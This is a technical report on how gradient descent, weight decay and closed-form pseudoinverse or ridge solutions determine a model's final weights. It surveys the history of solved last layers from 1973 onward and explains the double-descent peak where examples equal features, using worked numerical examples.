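Gradient descent learns directions with large singular values faster than those with small ones. After ten updates on the small example at a learning rate of 0.1, it has learned 97 per cent of the component along (1, 1, 2), where σ² = 3, and 65 per cent of the component along (1, −1, 0), where σ² = 1. The best fixed learning rate is 2/(σ²_max + σ²_min), where σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value. For the example this is 0.5, which halves the distance to the solution with every update.

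Gradient descent is much slower on the near-duplicates from the previous section, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0.01, 1), whose σ² values are about 4 and 0.00005. At a learning rate of 0.4, it learns about 2 per cent of the weak component in 1,000 updates and needs about 230,000 to learn 99 per cent. The minimum-norm solution for targets 4 and 5 is (2, 100, 2), but after 1,000 updates the weights are about (2.2, 2.0, 2.2) and both predictions are close to 4.5. A training run of ordinary length may therefore never get near the minimum-norm solution, and in this case that keeps the weights small.

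### The solution nearest the start

Suppose the weights start at (1, 1, −1). This vector produces zero on both training examples, just as zero weights do. The errors and updates are therefore the same as before, and every point on the path is shifted by (1, 1, −1). Gradient descent ends at (2, 3, 2), which fits both examples exactly and has a squared norm of 17 instead of 14. If it starts at (10, 10, −10), it ends at (11, 12, −7), with a squared norm of 314.

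In general, no update can change the null-space part of the weights, so whatever null-space part the start has is still there at the end. If z₀ is that part, the limit is

Φ⁺y + z₀.

Kammerer and Nashed proved this for any start, and *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) makes the same point for kernel methods, which are linear models with a possibly infinite number of features. Gradient descent still reaches the minimum-norm solution from a nonzero start inside the row space. For example, it still ends at (1, 2, 3) if it starts at (1, 1, 2).

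So gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to its start, which is not always the one with the smallest weights. If the weights are written as w₀ + v, where w₀ is the start and v is the change, the equations become Φv = y − Φw₀. The change starts at zero, so by the row-space argument it ends at the smallest v that solves them. In the example, gradient descent starts at (1, 1, −1) and ends at (2, 3, 2), which is 3.7 away, while the minimum-norm solution (1, 2, 3) is 4.1 away. As Gunasekar and colleagues point out, the learning rate, momentum and batch size do not affect which solution it reaches, although the momentum result needs a zero start.

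The solution nearest the starting weights is small only if those weights are small. Most software starts the weights at random values. If each weight has mean zero and variance ν², and the n examples are independent, the null-space part of the starting weights has an expected squared norm of ν²(d − n). Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, simulated 20 examples and up to 100 features, with a starting variance of 1/d. At 100 features, the null-space part has an expected squared norm of 0.8, and training does not change it. Their bound on the test error includes the starting variance only in a term that shrinks to zero during training. The proof assumes that the trained weights lie in the row space, which holds when the weights start at zero but not when they start at random values.

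### Early stopping and weight decay

Starting from small weights helps keep the final weights small. So does stopping before the fit is exact, because gradient descent from zero has then learned only part of each component. Ridge regression also learns only part of each component, a share of σ²/(σ² + λ), and the two methods give similar results if λ = 1/(ηt). Both learn little of the components with small σ. Ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to λ = 1. In the example, gradient descent has then learned 97 and 65 per cent of the two components, and ridge regression 75 and 50 per cent. For very small learning rates, the two shares never differ by more than about 20 percentage points.

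The similarity depends on a zero start. Ridge regression pulls the weights towards zero, whereas early stopping keeps them near wherever they began.

Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every update:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηΦᵀ(y − Φw).

Gradient descent with weight decay minimizes the ridge regression loss, so it converges to the ridge solution from any starting point if the learning rate is small enough. The data contributes nothing to the null-space part of the weights, which is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every update and decays to zero. The table compares the three methods on the small example.

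| Training | From (0, 0, 0) | From (1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent until it converges | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 2) |
| Stopped after 10 updates at η = 0.1 | (1.13, 1.78, 2.92) | (2.13, 2.78, 1.92) |
| Weight decay with λ = 1 until it converges | (0.88, 1.38, 2.25) | (0.88, 1.38, 2.25) |

With λ = 1 the fit is poor. A smaller λ fits better but takes longer to remove the influence of the starting weights. With λ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.5 and a start at (1, 1, −1), the weights after 10 updates are about (1.95, 2.94, 2.04), and both predictions are within 0.03 of their targets. The weights then keep moving along the line of near-exact fits, and after 1,000 updates they are about (1.01, 2.00, 2.98), close to the minimum-norm solution. Stopping when the training error levelled off would leave most of the starting weights' influence in place.

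*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* compared image classifiers trained with and without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, and all of them classified at least 99.8 per cent of the training images correctly either way. Weight decay improved test accuracy in five of seven comparisons, with changes ranging from −0.3 to +1.6 percentage points. The largest gain was for a version of AlexNet, from 79.7 to 81.2 per cent. The paper concludes that regularisers such as weight decay help when properly tuned but are unlikely to be the fundamental reason these networks predict well. It also warns that a small norm is a poor guide to test error.

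These networks are tiny by current standards, and their results cannot be applied to large language models. Those models usually use weight decay too, but they train on most of their text only once or a few times and do not fit it exactly. They have no line of exact fits along which weight decay could reduce the norm of the weights, so any benefit of weight decay must come from something else.

### Whole networks that barely change

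The row-space argument needs outputs that are linear in the weights, and in a network with several layers they are not. But any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. Collect all the network's parameters, from every layer, in a vector θ that starts at θ₀. As long as θ stays close to θ₀, the outputs on the training examples are approximately

f(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀),

where J is a table with one row per example and one column per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that example's output changes with that parameter. Fitting the data then means solving J(θ − θ₀) = y − f(θ₀), which has the same form as Φw = y. The unknown is now the change in the parameters, and it always starts at zero. Gradient descent therefore reaches the smallest total change in all the parameters that fits the data, and this is true of large starts as well as small ones.

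Researchers call training in this regime lazy, or linearised. It occurs in very wide networks whose starting weights have a suitable scale, because tiny changes to very many weights add up to the required change in the output. The derivative of the output with respect to a last-layer weight is the feature that the weight multiplies, so Φ makes up some of the columns of J, and the other columns belong to the backbone. The smallest total change in the weights alters both the last layer and the backbone, so the last layer does only part of the fitting and does not end at the minimum-norm solution for its own features.

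The linear approximation works well for the two-weight network from the start of the report, f(x) = W·ReLU(θx), when both weights start at 10. For x = 1 and positive θ, the output is θW, which starts at 100. To reach a target of 101, the approximation predicts that each weight will rise by 0.05, and gradient descent does take them to about 10.05. The feature, ReLU(θx), changes by half a per cent.

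If both weights start at 0.1, the output is 0.01. A target of 1.01 requires the same change in the output, but the linear approximation now predicts that each weight will rise by 5, which would give an output of 26. The weights actually rise to about 1.005, and the feature grows tenfold. Starting small gives a linear last layer its small weights, but it can therefore also take a whole network out of the regime where the linear argument holds.

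When the features change, the rows of J change too. Each update is still a weighted sum of the current rows, but the sum of many updates need not lie in the row space of any one J, so gradient descent may not end at the nearest exact fit. For example, if the two-weight network starts at θ = 0.1 and W = 0.5 with a target of 1, gradient descent with very small steps ends at about (0.94, 1.06), while the nearest exact fit is about (0.89, 1.12). *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) describes the same problem for networks in general. The linear analysis applies near an exact fit, but earlier updates may already have changed the null-space part, so the solution is not guaranteed to have minimum norm.

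*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) predicted the test error of the minimal-norm solution in wide networks and tested whether gradient descent finds that solution. For lazy training, the paper relied on an established result that it does. With a small initialization and an output scaling that forces the weights to move far, gradient descent did not recover the minimal-norm solution.

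Without weight decay, a last layer W trained along with the backbone still contains updates that gradient descent made with earlier features, and these updates can have a component in the null space of the final features. Weight decay partly fixes this. When training with squared loss and weight decay stops changing W, the decay and the gradient must cancel, so λW = Φᵀ(Y − ΦW), where Φ holds the final features. Solving for W gives the ridge solution for those features, regardless of how far the backbone has moved or where W started.

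## Networks whose last layer is solved instead of trained, 1973 to 2026

One can compute the last layer instead of training it if a formula gives the weights that gradient descent approaches. The practice goes back to two papers from 1973. Teuvo Kohonen and Matti Ruohonen used the pseudoinverse to build a memory from fixed vectors. Gene Golub and Victor Pereyra used it to fit models whose features have their own unknown parameters, as a backbone's features do.

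### Memories

In *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, Kohonen and Ruohonen wanted a matrix that maps each key to its stored response. If the keys are the rows of Φ and the responses are the rows of Y, perfect recall means ΦW = Y, and they chose W = Φ⁺Y.

Small weights make a memory less sensitive to noise in its keys. If every entry of a key has an independent random error of variance ν², each weight multiplies one of these errors, so the expected squared error in the response is ν²‖W‖_F². Of all the matrices that return the correct responses to the clean keys, Φ⁺Y therefore has the smallest expected error. When the small example is treated as a memory with keys (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and responses 4 and 5, the expected squared error is 14ν² for the minimum-norm weights (1, 2, 3) and 314ν² for (11, 12, −7). Noise perpendicular to every key does not change the response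 of the minimum-norm weights. Adding half of (1, 1, −1) to the first key gives (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), for which (1, 2, 3) still returns 4, while another exact fit, (2, 3, 2), returns 5.5.

This argument works because the new inputs are noisy copies of the stored ones. It gives no reason to expect good answers for inputs of a new kind.

The physicist John Hopfield proposed another kind of memory in 1982, a network of d units that all feed into one another. Each unit has the value +1 or −1 and repeatedly takes the sign of a weighted sum of the units' values. A pattern is stored if the network stays in it once it gets there. Hopfield's weights were proportional to ΦᵀΦ with the diagonal set to zero, and with them the network can store only about 14 random patterns per 100 units. In 1985 Léon Personnaz, Isabelle Guyon and Gérard Dreyfus replaced them with W = Φ⁺Φ, the minimum-norm solution of ΦW = Φ.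 This matrix projects onto the row space, so it leaves every stored pattern unchanged, however similar the patterns are. It also removes any part of an error that lies outside the row space, but that part shrinks as the number of independent patterns grows. When there are n = d independent patterns, W is the identity matrix, so the network stays in any state and corrects no errors.

### Random hidden layers

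David Broomhead and David Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, applied the pseudoinverse to networks with a hidden layer. Each of their features depends only on the distance between the input and a fixed point, called a centre. Using one centre per example makes Φ square and allows an exact fit. Because an exact fit also reproduces noise, they suggested using fewer centres than examples and solving for the output weights by least squares.

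In 1992, Wouter Schmidt, Martin Kraaijveld and Robert Duin gave the hidden layer random weights and computed the output weights by least squares. Galashov and colleagues trace a close relative, the random vector functional-link network, to papers by Yoh-Han Pao and co-workers from 1992 and 1994. This network also connects the inputs directly to the outputs, which amounts to adding the raw inputs to Φ as extra columns.

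The best-known version is the extreme learning machine of Guang-Bin Huang, Qin-Yu Zhu and Chee-Kheong Siew (2006). It has three steps:

1. Draw the weights and constant terms of the hidden layer at random.
2. Run the n training inputs through the hidden layer and collect its outputs in Φ.
3. Set W = Φ⁺Y.

Huang and colleagues reported that the algorithm learned thousands of times faster than the usual methods for training such networks and predicted well in most of their tests. It is fast because it passes through the data once and solves one linear system.

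The case for these networks' accuracy rested partly on the minimum norm. In *Matrix Pseudoinversion for Image Neural Processing*, Cancelliere, Gai and colleagues repeat the argument that Φ⁺Y reaches the lowest possible training error with the smallest weights, and that a theorem by Peter Bartlett links small weights to good predictions. But they also note that in most cases of interest there are far fewer hidden units than examples. Least squares then usually has only one solution, so that solution has the minimum norm even if its weights are very large.

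Cancelliere and colleagues tested the method by predicting how far a star's colour shifts its measured position. They used 11 inputs, 10,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples. The table gives the root-mean-square test error (the square root of the average squared error) at each method's best layer size. For the solved networks, this error is averaged over ten random draws.

| Method | Hidden units | Test error |
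|---|---|---|
| All weights trained by gradient descent | 90 | 3.81 |
| Textbook formula (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY | 60 | 9.43 |
| Textbook formula with a ridge penalty | 90 | 7.69 |
| Singular values, sigmoid units, hidden weights between −1 and 1 | 88 | 8.52 |
| Singular values, tanh units, hidden weights within ±1/√(number of units) | 573 | 1.77 |

The last two rows use the same solver, so the large difference between them comes from the hidden layer. A random layer therefore still needs tuning, although trying a setting takes little computation.

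The best method was also unstable. Its test error peaked at about 250 hidden units and then fell. This peak is far below the interpolation threshold for 10,000 examples. Cancelliere and colleagues found that the smallest singular value of Φ was close to MATLAB's default cut-off at that size. In larger layers this value probably fell below the cut-off, so the solver discarded the corresponding direction instead of dividing by a tiny number. Raising the cut-off greatly reduced the peak. They describe the resulting increase in error as slight, but the mean error was now 4.12, more than twice the earlier best and above the trained network's 3.81.

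The tiny singular values arise because small hidden weights keep each tanh unit in the middle of its range, where it is almost linear. If the units were exactly linear, 11 inputs and a constant could produce at most 12 independent features, however many units there were. The other directions exist only because tanh is slightly curved there.

Nikitaras (2024) reported a more extreme case in *Solving least-squares problems involving large dense matrices*. His network had 1,000 tanh units with two inputs, and he estimated the condition number of Φ at about 10³¹, far beyond what double precision can resolve. After discarding singular values below 10⁻⁸ of the largest, he still predicted a smooth function with an average error of about 10⁻⁷. The minimum norm does matter here, even with 5,000 examples, because so many directions in weight space had almost no effect on the fit.

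### Objections and replies

In 2008 Lipo Wang and Chunru Wan objected that Broomhead and Lowe, Pao and others had already published the essence of the extreme learning machine, so it did not need a new name. Huang replied that the earlier networks were different because Pao's had direct connections from input to output, and Broomhead and Lowe's units all shared one fixed width. These differences change which columns Φ contains, but the method in every case is a least-squares fit on untrained features, so the objection seems right about the method.

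Another objection is that random features cannot adapt to the task. Huang, Lei Chen and Siew answered by proving that a network with enough random hidden units can approximate any continuous function, but the number of units may be enormous. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that, for the hardest targets in a certain class of smooth functions, the squared error of m fixed features on p inputs cannot fall faster than m^(−2/p), while the error of m trained features falls as 1/m. With 20 inputs, halving the error may take about 1,000 times as many fixed features but only twice as many trained ones.

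Using the data to choose the random features is a partial remedy. Nikitaras used a method by Bolager and colleagues that builds each hidden unit from two training inputs, favouring pairs that lie close together but have very different targets. His networks with 15,000 hidden units misclassified about 2 per cent of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The three deep networks that Han, Papyan and Donoho trained on MNIST with squared loss in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss* (2021) misclassified 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. Those networks also had many more layers, so training is not the only difference.

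In 2012, Huang and colleagues addressed the concern about instability with a version that uses ridge regression. In the astronomical test above, a ridge penalty helped the textbook formula only a little.

### Variable projection

Golub and Pereyra did not fix the features. They considered models that are linear in some unknowns and nonlinear in others, as a network is linear in W and nonlinear in its backbone parameters θ. For any θ, the best linear weights are Φ(θ)⁺Y. Substituting them into the squared loss leaves

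‖Y − Φ(θ)Φ(θ)⁺Y‖²,

which depends on θ alone. The method is called variable projection because the projection ΦΦ⁺ varies with θ.

Suppose a decaying quantity w·e^(−θx) is measured as 2 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With q = e^(−θ), the feature takes the values 1 and q, the best weight is w = (2 + q)/(1 + q²), and the remaining loss is 5 − (2 + q)²/(1 + q²). This depends only on q, so the search is over one unknown instead of two. The loss is 0.5 at q = 1 (θ = 0) and zero at q = 1/2, where w = 2.

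The remaining loss depends only on the subspace that the features span, so *Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks* (2026) studies training as a search over subspaces.

The gradient with respect to θ takes little computation. A change in θ affects the loss directly through the features and indirectly through the re-solved W. At the best W, the loss has zero slope in W, so the indirect effect vanishes. It is therefore enough to solve for W, hold it fixed, and compute the ordinary gradient for the backbone. Newman, Ruthotto and colleagues (2020), in *Train Like a (Var)Pro*, warn that this gradient becomes inaccurate if the solve is inaccurate. Some faster methods, such as Gauss–Newton, replace the outputs with a linear approximation in θ at each step. These methods do require the derivative of W with respect to θ, and Golub and Pereyra worked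 out the derivative of the pseudoinverse for this purpose.

With too few examples, variable projection has nothing to work on. If the n feature vectors are independent for every θ, the solved last layer fits the targets perfectly whatever θ is, the remaining loss is zero everywhere, and the backbone gets no gradient. A small ridge penalty changes this. The smallest value of the penalised loss is then

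λ · trace(Yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For small λ this is about λ times the squared norm of the minimum-norm solution, or 14λ in the small example. Training the backbone then means finding features for which smaller last-layer weights are enough.

Early applications of variable projection to neural networks used shallow networks. According to *VPNet* (2020), the method of Pereyra and co-workers worked only with a single hidden layer. Newman and colleagues extended variable projection to deep networks and to cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, there is no formula for the best last layer, so they find it by an iterative method.

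They first trained networks to imitate two physical simulations, using variable projection with Gauss–Newton steps on the backbone. For a chemical reaction in a moving fluid, with 400 training examples and 8 features, the average relative test error was 0.0060, against 0.0116 for Adam on all the weights. For electric currents in the ground, with 8,000 examples and 16 features, it was 0.0199 against 0.2904. Adam had twice as much computation in both cases. But solving the last layer was not enough by itself to beat Adam. With L-BFGS instead of Gauss–Newton on the backbone, variable projection had an error of 0.0260 on the fluid problem.

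On CIFAR-10, by contrast, carefully tuned gradient descent with momentum gave a small network the highest test accuracy, 72.95 per cent, compared with 68.05 per cent for variable projection with Gauss–Newton and 66.34 per cent for Adam. Variable projection lowered the training loss faster but left a larger gap between training and test performance. In all these experiments the examples far outnumbered the features, so any advantage came from faster or better optimisation and not from choosing the smallest of many exact fits.

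### How close ordinary training comes

With weight decay, a last layer that has stopped changing is the ridge solution for its features, as the previous section showed. Han and colleagues measured how close it is before then. They trained image classifiers with squared loss, momentum-free theory aside, in the ordinary way, with gradient descent on batches and weight decay. Write W* for the ridge solution for the features at a given moment. In the notation used here, their split of the loss is

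loss(W) = loss(W*) + (1/2n)‖Φ(W − W*)‖² + (λ/2)‖W − W*‖².

The first term is the loss of the best possible last layer, and the other two make up the deviation. The split is exact because the loss has zero slope at W*, so there is no first-order term in W − W*.

Han and colleagues tracked both parts in three types of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on five image datasets with ten classes each. From early in training, the deviation was negligible compared with the least-squares part. Their paper plots the sizes but doesn't give numerical values. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) describes the gap more cautiously as "rather small". The results for ResNet and DenseNet on STL-10, a dataset with larger images and few labelled examples, differed from the rest. Han and colleagues suspect that the larger images made optimisation harder.

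W can be far from W* even when the deviation in the loss is small. In the late stage of training, the features of all images in a class move towards their class average, which Han and colleagues call neural collapse. The rows of Φ then approach just ten different vectors, however many images there are. With hundreds of features, W can therefore differ from W* along most directions while hardly changing any output. Such a difference shows up only in the last term of the split, which is small when λ is small. In the conference version of the paper, Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) note that the variation within classes never quite reached zero, so differences along these directions still changed the outputs slightly.

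Solving the last layer should help most where the trained layer lags behind the exact solution. Galashov and colleagues proved a bound on how much of the possible improvement a single gradient step on the last layer can achieve, even at the best learning rate. The bound falls as the singular values of Φ spread out. If the current error is split equally between the two singular directions of the small example, where σ² is 3 and 1, one step achieves at most 80 per cent of the improvement from an exact solve. For the near-duplicates from the earlier sections, the limit is about 50 per cent.

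In 2025 experiments, Galashov and colleagues solved the last layer at every step and trained the backbone by gradient descent. Each solve used only a batch of the data, so they kept each solution close to the previous one. On QM9, a set of about 133,000 small molecules with 12 properties to predict, this consistently beat ordinary training with squared loss when the backbone used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the two were about equal. They conjecture that Adam's separate step size for each weight partly makes up for a poor last layer.

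Solving for the last layer can also stall training. If every feature is perpendicular to the targets, the best W is zero, and so is the backbone's gradient, which is proportional to W. They proved that infinitely wide networks avoid this with probability one, under conditions that include distinct inputs and no ridge penalty. The extra computation slowed training by 10 to 15 per cent for large batches, and training took up to 2.4 times as long with batches of 32 and 4,096 features. On classification, the method matched cross-entropy when there was a small or moderate number of classes and did worse when there were many.

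## The peak in test error when examples equal features, 1989 to 2026

A last layer solved exactly, without a penalty, often predicts much worse when the number of training examples n is close to the number of features d than it would with fewer examples or with more. Its test error peaks near n = d whether n or d is varied.

### A third example spoils the fit

The small example has two inputs with features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), targets 4 and 5, and the minimum-norm solution (1, 2, 3). Suppose these are the true weights, and we add a third input with features (1, 1, 2.01). The correct target is 9.03, but a measurement error of 0.1 turns it into 9.13. There are now three equations and three unknowns, and the only solution is (−9, −8, 13). The squared norm rises from 14 to 314, and the prediction for (1, 0, 0) drops from 1 to −9.

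The third feature vector is almost the sum of the first two, so the Gram matrix is nearly singular. Its largest eigenvalue is about 9 and its smallest about 0.00001. The weights that fit the first two examples are still (1 + t, 2 + t, 3 − t), and they predict 9.03 − 0.01t for the third. Raising that prediction by 0.1 to fit the measurement error takes t = −10, which makes the weights (−9, −8, 13). Without the error, the weights would have been (1, 2, 3), so a change this large requires both a noisy target and a nearly singular matrix.

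Adding more examples fixes this problem. For instance, adding a fourth example, (1, 0, 0) with target 1, returns the least-squares weights to about (1.00, 2.00, 3.03), because it constrains the weights along the direction (1, 1, −1), where the other examples barely constrain them.

Adding features also fixes the problem. With the original three examples and a fourth feature whose values are 0, 0 and 1, the minimum-norm weights are about (1.00, 2.00, 3.00, 0.10). The new weight accounts for the error of 0.1 and hardly changes predictions for inputs in which the new feature is small.

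### Found, forgotten and named

In 1983 Leo Breiman and David Freedman calculated the expected error of least squares on Gaussian features, but only up to the point where the number of features d equals the number of examples n. F. Vallet, J.-G. Cailton and Ph. Refregier observed the whole peak in 1989, in experiments that fitted classifiers to artificial data with the pseudoinverse. Manfred Opper and three co-authors gave a first theory in 1990, proving for particular settings, in the limit of very many features, that the pseudoinverse solution improves as soon as n/d moves away from 1. In 2000 Robert Duin, who had worked on random hidden layers in 1992, found the same peak on real data by varying the number of features while keeping the examples fixed.

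Few people outside this circle noticed. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal plotted such curves for several kinds of model and named the shape "double descent", because the error falls, rises to a peak at n = d, and falls again. They reported that earlier researchers had overlooked it. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter to the journal by Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), corrected this claim and is the source for most of the history above. Loog and colleagues acknowledged that the 2019 paper went well beyond the pseudoinverse by finding the same shape in two-layer networks and random forests.

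Part of the neglect may come from the expectation that more data improves a model. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) quotes several authors who take this for granted. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) offers another reason. Statisticians traditionally measured a method's error on its training inputs, with freshly drawn noise in the targets. A model that fits the training data exactly returns the old noisy target for each of those inputs, however many features it has. Its error by this measure is therefore the same for every d above n, so no second descent can appear.

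### How high the peak is

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the error on both sides of the peak. In their simplest model, the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, and each target is the output of some true weights β plus noise of variance σ². The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖β‖²/σ²,

the variance of the noiseless targets divided by the variance of the noise. The error is the average squared gap between the prediction and the noiseless answer, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. As n and d grow with d/n fixed at γ, the error of the minimum-norm solution for γ > 1 approaches

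1 − 1/γ + (1/SNR)/(γ − 1).

Both terms come from splitting the weights. The targets are y = Φβ + ε, where ε is the noise, so the solution Φ⁺y equals Φ⁺Φβ + Φ⁺ε. The matrix Φ⁺Φ keeps the part of β in the row space and drops the part in the null space. The gap between β and the solution therefore consists of the dropped part and Φ⁺ε, which lies in the row space. These are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and with equal-variance features the total is the prediction error.

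For Gaussian features, the row space is a randomly oriented n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space. On average it contains a share n/d of ‖β‖², so the dropped part is a share 1 − n/d, or 1 − 1/γ with γ = d/n.

The noise part has expected squared length σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹. Each entry is 1 over the squared distance from one example's feature vector to the space spanned by the other n − 1 feature vectors. That space has d − n + 1 dimensions orthogonal to it, so for Gaussian features the squared distance is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard normal variables. The reciprocal of such a sum has mean 1/(d − n − 1). The n diagonal entries therefore add up to n/(d − n − 1) on average, which tends to 1/(γ − 1), and dividing σ² by ‖β‖² gives the factor 1/SNR.

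The same arithmetic applies to the small example. The third feature vector is 0.0058 from the plane that the first two span, and 1 divided by the square of that distance is 30,000. Multiplying by the squared target error, 0.01, gives 300, which is the rise in the squared norm from 14 to 314.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the Gaussian case for finite n and d by a similar argument. The expected error is infinite when d is n − 1, n or n + 1. Any single data set gives a finite error, but nearly dependent rows occur often enough, and raise the error enough, that the average diverges. With an SNR of 4 and 512 features, their formula gives an error of 0.91 for 64 examples, 11.4 for 500 and 0.26 for 1,000.

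For γ < 1, the fit loses no part of β, and the limiting error is (1/SNR)·γ/(1 − γ). The table gives the error on both sides of γ = 1 for an SNR of 4 and ‖β‖ = 1.

| d/n | Error from the lost part of β | Error from noise | Total | Squared norm of the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
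| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Past the peak, the error falls again, but only to 0.75, at γ = 2. That is a quarter below the error from predicting zero and three times the error at γ = 0.5. Beyond γ = 2 the weights shrink towards zero and the error rises back towards 1, so the solution at γ = 10 has a much smaller norm than the one at γ = 2 but predicts worse. With an SNR of 1 or less, the minimum-norm solution is worse than predicting zero at every γ > 1. Simulations by Hastie and colleagues with 200 examples lie close to these curves.

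The second descent can reach a lower error than any model before the peak when the smaller models lack features that the target depends on. Belkin and colleagues considered targets that depend on 100 features, with 40 examples and an SNR of 25, and gave the model a random subset of the features. The test error, which includes the noise in the new targets, is 1.04 for predicting zero, 1.7 with 20 features, infinite with 39 to 41, and 1.6 with 60. With all 100 features it is 0.67, which is lower than with any subset of 40 or fewer. Each added feature recovers some signal that acted as noise in the smaller model.

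That advantage depends on choosing the features without regard to their usefulness. Belkin and colleagues also add the features in order of usefulness, with the jth feature's squared weight proportional to 1/j². Their formula then gives an error of about 0.12 with the best 14 features and 0.67 with all 100. A trained backbone lies between these cases, since training shapes its features to the task. Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could significantly change how an exact fit behaves.

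### A well-tuned penalty removes the peak

Vallet and his co-authors had already shown in 1989 that some regularisation helps. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved how much, for Gaussian features of equal variance. The best ridge penalty is

λ = dσ²/‖β‖² = d/SNR,

whatever the number of examples. With 500 features and an SNR of 4 it is 125. With this penalty, an additional example never raises the expected error.

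The proof is short. With the best λ, the expected error is the average of a sum with one term for each of the d singular directions of Φ,

σ²/(s² + λ),

where s is the singular value. Adding a row to Φ can raise its singular values but never lower them, so no term grows. Without the penalty, each new row up to n = d adds a new nonzero singular value, often a tiny one, and so a new and possibly huge term σ²/s². The penalty caps every term at σ²/λ = ‖β‖²/d, which is the average error from not learning that direction at all.

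Putting the limiting distribution of the singular values into this formula, again at an SNR of 4, gives errors of 0.35 at γ = 0.9, 0.43 at 1.1, 0.64 at 2 and 0.92 at 10. The peak has gone, and the penalty improves on the minimum-norm solution everywhere, though only slightly at γ = 10. Hastie and colleagues proved that this holds at every γ and every SNR when the features have equal variance. (With unequal variances, the best penalty can be zero.)

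In the small example, ridge regression with λ = 0.01 on the three examples gives weights of about (1.00, 1.99, 3.03) instead of (−9, −8, 13). Its prediction for the noisy third target is off by 0.04.

The SNR is unknown in practice, so λ has to be chosen from the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model on all examples but one, tests it on the one left out, and averages the error after doing this for every example. Hastie and colleagues proved that, in the limit of large n and d, choosing λ this way works as well as knowing the best value. However, Viering and Loog report from the older literature that performance is very sensitive to λ, so a rough guess may not be enough.

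More data can increase the expected error of ridge regression even when the penalty λ is tuned for each sample size. Nakkiran and colleagues show this with two features. With probability 0.98 an example has features (1, 0) and target 1, and otherwise it has features (0, 1) and a target of +20 or −20 at random. With the best λ for each sample size, the expected error is below 8.157 with one example and above 8.179 with two. Ridge regression has to use the same λ for both features, although a large penalty is best for the noisy feature and no penalty is best for the clean one. The increase is tiny, and the case is artificial because the noise depends entirely on which feature is present.

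Their experiments cover cases that the proofs do not. They passed Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, through a random ReLU layer and fitted the output weights by ridge regression. The best penalty removed the peak, whether they varied the number of examples or the number of features. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using cross-entropy and weight decay. Tuning the weight decay for each width largely removed the peak in test error, but no single value was best for all widths. The linear theory suggests an explanation for the CIFAR-100 results but does not prove it, because those experiments trained whole networks with a different loss.

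### Where the peak appears, and when it moves

Without a penalty, hardly any choice of features avoids the peak. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proved that noise in the targets adds an expected error of at least

σ²·n/(d + 1 − n)

whenever d ≥ n. The bound requires little more than noise of at least σ² in every target and feature vectors that are linearly independent with probability one. It covers random deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions such as tanh, as well as polynomial features. At d = n it equals nσ², and for 500 examples and 512 features it is about 38σ². Better features can therefore reduce an unpenalised fit's sensitivity to noise only so far.

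The theorem does not say that the error is highest exactly at n = d, and it does not cover ridge regression. Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, constructed two cases with a peak where examples outnumber features. In one, the inputs are a signal along a single direction plus noise of length about 1, the targets depend only on the signal, and the fit uses a fixed ridge penalty μ². As the number of examples varies, the error has a peak at

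d/n = 1/(1 + μ²).

With μ = 1, the peak is at twice as many examples as features. A penalty fixed in advance can thus shift the peak instead of removing it.

In the other case there is no penalty. A share π of the examples has Gaussian features, and the rest lie along one fixed direction. Test error peaks when the ratio of features to examples, d/n, equals π. With 1,000 examples, 600 of them Gaussian, the peak is at 600 features. The other 400 examples all lie along the same direction, so they do almost nothing to determine the weights along the remaining 599. The peak's location depends on how many examples inform each direction. The early peak in Cancelliere and colleagues' random tanh layers is consistent with this, since their features varied very little along most directions.

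Test error can have several peaks when the features have very unequal variances. If a method solves for the last layer on batches, the peak occurs when the batch size, not the data set size, is close to the number of features, d.

Other ways of fitting may avoid the peak. Duin found in 2000 that the linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, improved steadily with more data. Viering and Loog report that theoretical results for related classifiers are consistent with this, but they also cite a 2018 study that found a peak with a loss from the same family.

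### Counting the parameters a prediction uses

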